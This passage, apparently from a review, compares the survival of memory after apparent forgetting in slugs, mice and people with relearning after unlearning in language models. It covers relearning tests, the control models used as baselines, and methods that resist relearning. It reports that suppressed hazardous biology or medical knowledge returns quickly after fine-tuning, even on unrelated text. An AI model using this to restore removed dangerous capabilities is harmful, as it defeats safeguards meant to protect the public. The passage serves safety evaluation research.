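In *Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure of its behavioral and synaptic expression in Aplysia*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2014) gave sea slugs a series of shocks to the tail. Such shocks make the slug withdraw its siphon for longer when touched, an effect that lasts for days. The researchers then used drugs to disrupt the memory. In one procedure, they reminded the slugs of the shocks and blocked the production of new proteins. In another, they inhibited an enzyme thought to maintain the memory. Both procedures returned the reflex to normal.

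A short course of further shocks, too weak to produce a lasting memory in untrained slugs, then brought the long response back. So the drugs had removed the behaviour but not every effect of training.

In nerve cells grown in a dish, the researchers imitated training with pulses of serotonin, a chemical that the shocks release in the animal, and the cells grew new contact points. The same kinds of drug treatment brought the number of contacts back to its original level, but the cells lost a seemingly arbitrary mixture of old and new ones. Chen and colleagues took this as a challenge to the idea that stable connections store the memory, since the original pattern of contacts was gone.

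The result with the living slugs is itself a case of savings, so it is as ambiguous as any other. The weak shocks may have revived a stored memory, or the first training may have left the slugs easier to sensitise. These explanations are hard to separate even in principle for this kind of memory, because the slug has only learned to react more strongly and has no particular pair or sequence to retain. The dish experiments do not settle the matter, since cells in a dish have no behaviour to restore.

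#### Recall without relearning

Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015) avoided relearning in *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*. They engineered mice so that hippocampal cells active during learning would later respond to light. The mice received shocks in a box. Some then got a drug that blocks protein synthesis, and these mice showed little fear of the box when they returned to it the next day.

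The researchers then shone light on the labelled cells while the mice were in a different box, and the mice froze, a sign of fear. The labelled cells in the drugged mice lacked the stronger connections and extra spines found in undrugged mice, but they had kept their pattern of connections with other labelled cells. Ryan and colleagues proposed that this pattern stores the memory, while the strengthened connections allow ordinary cues to retrieve it.

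Of the four studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that the content of a memory can survive when an animal no longer shows it. A higher learning rate can't explain the freezing, because the mice were not learning during the test. But the mice failed to recall the box because a drug had interrupted the memory within a day of its formation, not because of disuse or extinction. Forgetting over months may work differently. Stimulating cells with light also bypasses whatever normally leads from a sight or smell to the memory, so the result shows what the cells can still do, but not that the mice would have relearned the fear any faster.

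### Which savings need a memory of the item

Knowing whether relearning benefits from a head start or a higher rate doesn't fully answer whether a memory of the old material survived, because a higher rate can be just as specific to that material as a head start. If someone learns 17–QUEEN faster than 17–RIVER only because they once learned it, they have kept something about that pair, whether they started closer to the criterion or gained more from each study trial. It matters more whether the advantage extends to other material.

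General improvement can't explain an advantage over re-paired controls, so the results of Nelson and of Groninger and Groninger must reflect a lasting effect of learning the particular pairs. That effect could be a weak memory of the whole pair, or only an unusual readiness to link the number and the word again.

The savings in reaching for a rotated cursor require people to remember much less. They can store the strategy in a few words, such as "aim to the right", and many could probably report it if asked before they began relearning. A strategy is a specific memory, but if people can report it, a simple question would reveal it as well as relearning does. Researchers in these experiments usually judge whether people have returned to baseline by watching how they reach, not by asking what they remember, so a return to baseline doesn't show that people have forgotten the strategy.

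A general gain in learning rate would not produce the rebound in the channel, because the force came back with no errors to learn from and countered the first push rather than the last one people had met. A remembered strategy might produce it, if people had decided to brace against the first push again, but then it is hard to see why the force would grow over 10 to 20 reaches and fade over the rest. Explaining the rabbits' hidden blink also requires a surviving effect of the original training, because the blink appeared without any retraining.

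Experimenters could apply both kinds of check to the same learners. Before relearning starts, they could ask people what they remember and hold errors at zero to see whether the old response returns. One group could then relearn the old disturbance, another learn its opposite and a third learn something unrelated. A surviving response should help the first group and hinder the second, while a general improvement in learning should help all three. If only the old disturbance became easier to learn, the old response did not return with errors held at zero and nobody could describe a strategy, the most likely remaining explanation would be a sensitivity to that particular error.

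## Unlearned language models that relearn quickly

Everything a language model has learned is stored in its weights, a long list of numbers that researchers can copy exactly. Training adjusts the weights step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Pretraining is the long first stage, on general text, and fine-tuning is shorter training afterwards for a particular purpose.

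Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge, ideally as if it had never been trained on that material. Developers may want to remove private or copyrighted text, or information that could help someone make a weapon. Repeating pretraining without the material is too expensive to do for every request, so most methods adjust the weights of the finished model. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text, which makes the model worse at predicting it. Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted topic towards a random pattern. Developers usually also try to protect the model's other abilities.

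Researchers use two standards of success. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, describe the goal as a model that behaves as if developers had trained it only on the remaining material. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard that applies to the weights. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure, then U has removed the fact only if

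I(U(θ), Y) = 0

The left side is the mutual information, or how much someone could learn about the answer from the weights after unlearning. If the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the weights should have come out the same, apart from random variation in training. For models, this is the equivalent of Michael Davis's strong form of forgetting, and it is also very hard to prove.

### Questions, multiple choice and probes

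Developers usually check unlearning by asking the model questions. If the model has to write the answer, the test resembles cued recall, with the question as the cue. The resemblance is only loose, because unlearning can change how readily a model gives an answer without changing the information in its weights. According to Deeb and Roger, earlier researchers recovered supposedly unlearned information by methods as simple as changing the format of the question.

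Multiple-choice tests resemble recognition tests in that the right answer is among the options, but the model has to pick the true answer, not identify something from its training. It may do this without the relevant knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a biology test with four options per question, on which always choosing the longest option scored 46 per cent, while blind guessing would score 25 per cent. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

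The researchers also used a version without a list of options. They measured the probability the model assigned to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. Human memory research has no close equivalent to this method, because the model neither produces an answer nor compares the options side by side.

Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If a probe can predict the right answer from the activations, the information is present even when the model answers wrongly. Probing is closer to recording adoptees' brain responses to Chinese tones than to testing recall or recognition. Probes can also miss information that is present. Deeb and Roger note that probes scored poorly on models treated with RMU, although people could still extract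 the knowledge with carefully designed prompts.

Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because answering a question leaves their weights unchanged. Researchers can therefore test a model any number of times before relearning without strengthening or disturbing what remains.

### Measuring savings in a model

For a model, savings is the reduction in the training needed to reach a criterion, compared with a control model that never had the material in its training. If the control needs Nc steps and the unlearned model needs Nu, the saving is

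S = (Nc − Nu) / Nc

Suppose the criterion is 80 per cent correct on a set of questions. If the control reaches it in 500 steps and the unlearned model in 50, the saving is (500 − 50) / 500, or 90 per cent.

The original training would be a poor baseline because the material was scattered through billions of tokens of other text in pretraining, while relearning uses text concentrated on one topic. The control model serves the same purpose as the new list in a human experiment, with the advantage that it learns exactly the same material as the relearning model.

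In 2024, Deeb and Roger considered the lack of such a baseline the main problem with relearning tests. If knowledge returned after a certain number of steps, nobody could tell from that number whether the knowledge had been hidden or removed. Several groups have since trained suitable controls.

The control must also be as capable as the unlearned model. In the example, the unlearned model took 50 steps. A weaker control that needed 2,000 steps would raise the saving to 97.5 per cent, and a stronger one that needed 40 would turn it into a loss of 25 per cent.

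Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, show how much general training can speed up the learning of facts that a model was never directly taught. They pretrained models with 7 billion weights on web text that included the capitals of countries, but kept errors in predicting the capitals from changing the weights. At several points in pretraining, they copied the model, removed this restriction from the copy, and measured how much text it needed to reach a fixed score. For one model, copies from the last three points needed 15, 11 and 1.8 per cent of the tokens that a new network with random weights needed. With the new network as the control, the last result would count as a saving of 98 per cent, although earlier training had never directly taught the model a capital.

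This advantage is partly learning to learn, but Marosi and Antal found that most of it was specific to the true capitals. They also taught the models a scrambled list that gave each country another country's capital, much like a re-paired control. A new network needed 1.3 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled list as the true one, while the model from the end of pretraining needed 12 times as many. That model had evidently learned much of what it needed from the rest of the text. A control model can therefore have much of the relevant information even if it was never trained on the material directly.

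### Savings against matched controls

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model could match every answer of a control that had never learned the material and still relearn it faster. They trained one small network on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual network to copy the English-only network's predictions on both English and Korean text until their outputs were almost identical.

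When both networks were then trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third network, which started from random weights and had also been trained to copy the English-only network, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only network. All three behaved alike before this training, so the faster one must have kept something in its weights that did not show in its outputs. Similarly, after a few reversed pushes, people in the reaching experiments kept some learning that did not show in their movements.

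Marosi and Antal compared models that had lost a skill with models that had never learned it. The first group had lost it either through unlearning or because training had stopped covering it. They matched the models on how well they predicted other text, so the two groups were about equally capable. The table gives the ratio of the tokens the second group needed to learn the skill to the tokens the first group needed to relearn it, and the saving this implies.

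| Skill | Multiple | Saving (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answering an attack on the king in chess | 5 to 20 | 80 to 95 |
| Closing rings in written chemical structures | 4 to 11 | 75 to 91 |
| Matching verbs to subjects in English | 0.8 to 2.7 | −25 to 63 |

In the chess comparison, both groups also started relearning from the same score, so the savings do not come from skill that was already visible. The results for English grammar are much less consistent. Neither removal method tested there lowered the skill to the level of a model that had never learned it, and Marosi and Antal found that the advantage depended on how far removal had lowered the skill.

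The choice of control can change the score just as much. Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used RMU to unlearn medicine in a model with 1.8 billion weights, then trained the model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model. They compared it with three models pretrained on data from which medical text had been filtered in different ways.

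| How the control avoided medical text | Control's tokens, as a multiple | Saving (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole medical documents left out | 1.5 | 33 |
| Medical words readable, but excluded from the training signal | 3 | 67 |
| Medical words replaced by a blank marker | 13 | 92 |

The same unlearned model saved a third of the work or nearly all of it, depending on the control. The control trained with whole documents left out had still learned some medicine from sentences in other documents. Replacing individual words removes more medical text, but it also slightly weakened the model's knowledge of biology, which may have made medicine harder to learn. The third control comes closest to having no medical knowledge, but the first is more like the unlearned model in everything else.

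### Relearning with and without the answers

In these comparisons, the relearning text taught the skill or subject that the researchers then tested, so only the difference in speed is evidence that something survived. Speed hardly matters when the relearning text doesn't contain the answers, because any answers that return, beyond what guessing would give, must come from the weights. This kind of test is closer to reinstatement in animals than to savings.

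In their test, Deeb and Roger divided a set of facts into five groups of 157, made the model unlearn all five, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that do not help predict one another, such as the years of unrelated events. De Bot and Stoessel had looked for a similar effect in people relearning Dutch.

Deeb and Roger measured recovery by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group by that of the original model after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, recovery was at least 88 per cent with all three unlearning methods they tried, as long as the methods had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. Most of the facts were therefore still in the weights.

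The result was different for invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, recovery was below 35 per cent, and guessing inflates even this figure. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2 per cent on the fifth group after training on the other four, so if the original model got nearly all of them right, a recovery of about 31 per cent would require no remaining knowledge of them. Unlearning had apparently removed these facts or hidden them from this test. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make its effects easier to reverse.

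Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could find facts known to be present. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 per cent, although the layers that had learned the birthdays had not changed. Retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83 per cent. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a failure to recover facts is weaker evidence than recovery, because an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, where retraining on other facts would not reach it.

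Xu and colleagues retrained models on the same material the models had unlearned. In one experiment, a model with 6 billion weights went through 100 successive rounds of unlearning by gradient ascent. Its accuracy on the unwanted material fell from 78.9 to 9.1 per cent, then rose to 80.0 per cent after a short period of relearning. Without a control model that had never been trained on the material, this recovery doesn't show how much had survived, because the model may have learned some of it afresh during relearning.

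Better evidence from the same experiment comes from the material the model was supposed to keep. Unlearning had also reduced accuracy on this material, from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent. Relearning restored it to 65.0 per cent, although the relearning text included only the unwanted material. Brief training on one set of texts is very unlikely to have taught the model the other set, so most of that knowledge must have remained in the weights after unlearning. Unlearning had disrupted the whole model instead of removing specific knowledge.

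Unrelated text can also undo unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues compared two ways of keeping models with 6.9 billion weights from answering questions about dangerous biology. They filtered the topic out of pretraining for some models and used circuit breaking on others. Circuit breaking diverts a trained model's internal activity when the topic comes up. Further training on text unrelated to biology quickly undid the circuit breaking, but the filtered models did no better on the biology questions than before. The filtered models serve as a control, showing that the unrelated text did not teach the answers.

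Marosi and Antal saw an even faster return in chess. They measured how a model's probability was split between legal replies to check and moves that left the king under attack. After unlearning by gradient ascent, they resumed ordinary training without any training signal from positions in check. Within 12 steps, legal replies had 81 to 91 per cent of this probability. In models that had never learned the skill, the share moved by less than 3 percentage points. The old response had returned without being retrained, as it did in the rebound in the reaching experiments.

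### Models that resist relearning

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered topic, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. These models had seen very little about the topic before, so this is resistance to learning rather than relearning, and an unlearned model should match it. The resistance has limits, however. Marosi and Antal point out that 300 million tokens is only 0.055 per cent of the text used to pretrain those models. In their own experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training text had contained very little of the programming language Rust made up half of its deficit with 2.1 per cent of the Rust text that an ordinary model had needed to reach the same level.

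Lee and colleagues slowed relearning by training a new network, with random weights, to copy the outputs of an unlearned model. The new network acquired the wanted abilities, but in several tests it relearned the unwanted ones almost as slowly as a network that had never had them, so its savings were close to zero. Another version of the method uses less computation by starting from a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation needed for retraining. Copying works less well if the original unlearning was poor. The detailed comparisons used small networks with two broad skills, Korean and arithmetic.

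Xu and colleagues report what they call seemingly irreversible forgetting of targeted material. A method that changes only the most influential weights lowered accuracy on the unwanted material from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent, and later training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5 per cent. The method also lowered accuracy on material to be kept, from 65.5 to 51.4 per cent. But this test did not retrain the model on any of the unwanted material, and in their main experiments a tenth of that material was enough to restore performance after other kinds of unlearning. Whether this model would relearn the material faster than a model never trained on it remains an open question.

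In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained the models most resistant to relearning. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, then took occasional gradient ascent steps on some of the removed documents throughout pretraining. For comparison, they trained models with filtering alone and applied RMU to copies of these. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

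| Weights (millions) | Filtered only | Filtered, then RMU | Filtered and suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The largest suppressed model needed about 20 times as many tokens as the filtered one, a saving of roughly −1,900 per cent, even though it had been exposed to more medical text during suppression. Its worse starting point does not explain the delay, because the RMU model did even worse on medical questions before relearning but needed only about 1.5 times as many tokens as the filtered one. Suppression seems to have made medicine harder to learn. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that a model retains nothing, just as it does not prove this of a rat that has stopped attending to a tone.

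The RMU column also suggests that Rathi and Radford underestimated how much their unlearned model had retained. RMU slowed learning by a third to a half even in models that had learned little medicine. A fairer control would be a never-trained model put through the same unlearning procedure. At the largest size, such a model needed 1.47 times as many tokens as the filtered one. Rathi and Radford's unlearned model needed 0.67 times as many as the document-filtered control. If both ratios held for the same models, the saving would be 1 − 0.67/1.47, or about 54 per cent, instead of 33. This is a rough estimate, because the two groups used different models, filters and amounts of RMU.

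### Intervention and overwriting

A model's weights do not decay with time, so a saved copy gives the same answers after a year without use. Models therefore have no retention interval in Ebbinghaus's sense and no forgetting curve. Unlearning deliberately changes behaviour, which makes it more like extinction than disuse. Suppressed knowledge also returns after unrelated training, which strengthens the resemblance. But gradient ascent works directly against particular predictions, while extinction only withholds the outcome, so the two may not leave similar traces.

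Researchers can also make many copies of a model before relearning and test each one differently. One copy can relearn the old material, another a scrambled version and a third something unrelated, all starting from the same state. With people and animals, experimenters have to use different individuals or give the same one the tests in succession.

Researchers can inspect a model's weights, but this is not yet conclusive because nobody can simply read a fact off them. Measures of internal activity can still reveal more than test scores. Xu and colleagues applied gradient ascent at three strengths, and accuracy on the unwanted material fell below 17 per cent each time. After relearning, the two milder versions recovered to about 80 per cent, while the strongest reached only 2 per cent. Before relearning, internal activity had shifted from the original model's by an average of about 10 and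 12 units in the milder versions and 133 in the strongest. The strongest treatment had also destroyed the model's other knowledge, so it was not successful unlearning.

The closest counterpart to disuse in a network is later training on something else, which overwrites earlier learning. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used this kind of training to imitate international adoption in speech-recognition networks. They trained networks on German, switched them abruptly to French, and kept training them on French long after they had lost their German. When they reconnected the sound-processing layers to the original German output layers, accuracy was 25.9 per cent, about the same as with scrambled input.

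The networks then relearned German to 70 per cent accuracy. They needed 14.3 per cent fewer steps than networks that had learned only French, and 12.8 per cent fewer than networks that had switched to French from English. The second comparison controls for having learned and lost some other language. These savings are far smaller than those for most of the unlearned skills, perhaps because long training on French had changed the weights more thoroughly than unlearning usually does, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

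Plantinga and colleagues also removed the part of the network that seemed to hold the trace, which nobody had done with the rabbits' cerebellum or the mice's extra spines. In earlier probes, the advantage that the German-then-French networks kept on German speech sounds was mostly in the earliest layers. The researchers swapped groups of layers between these networks and the French-only ones, then measured relearning again. Swapping the earliest layers reduced the difference in relearning speed the most.
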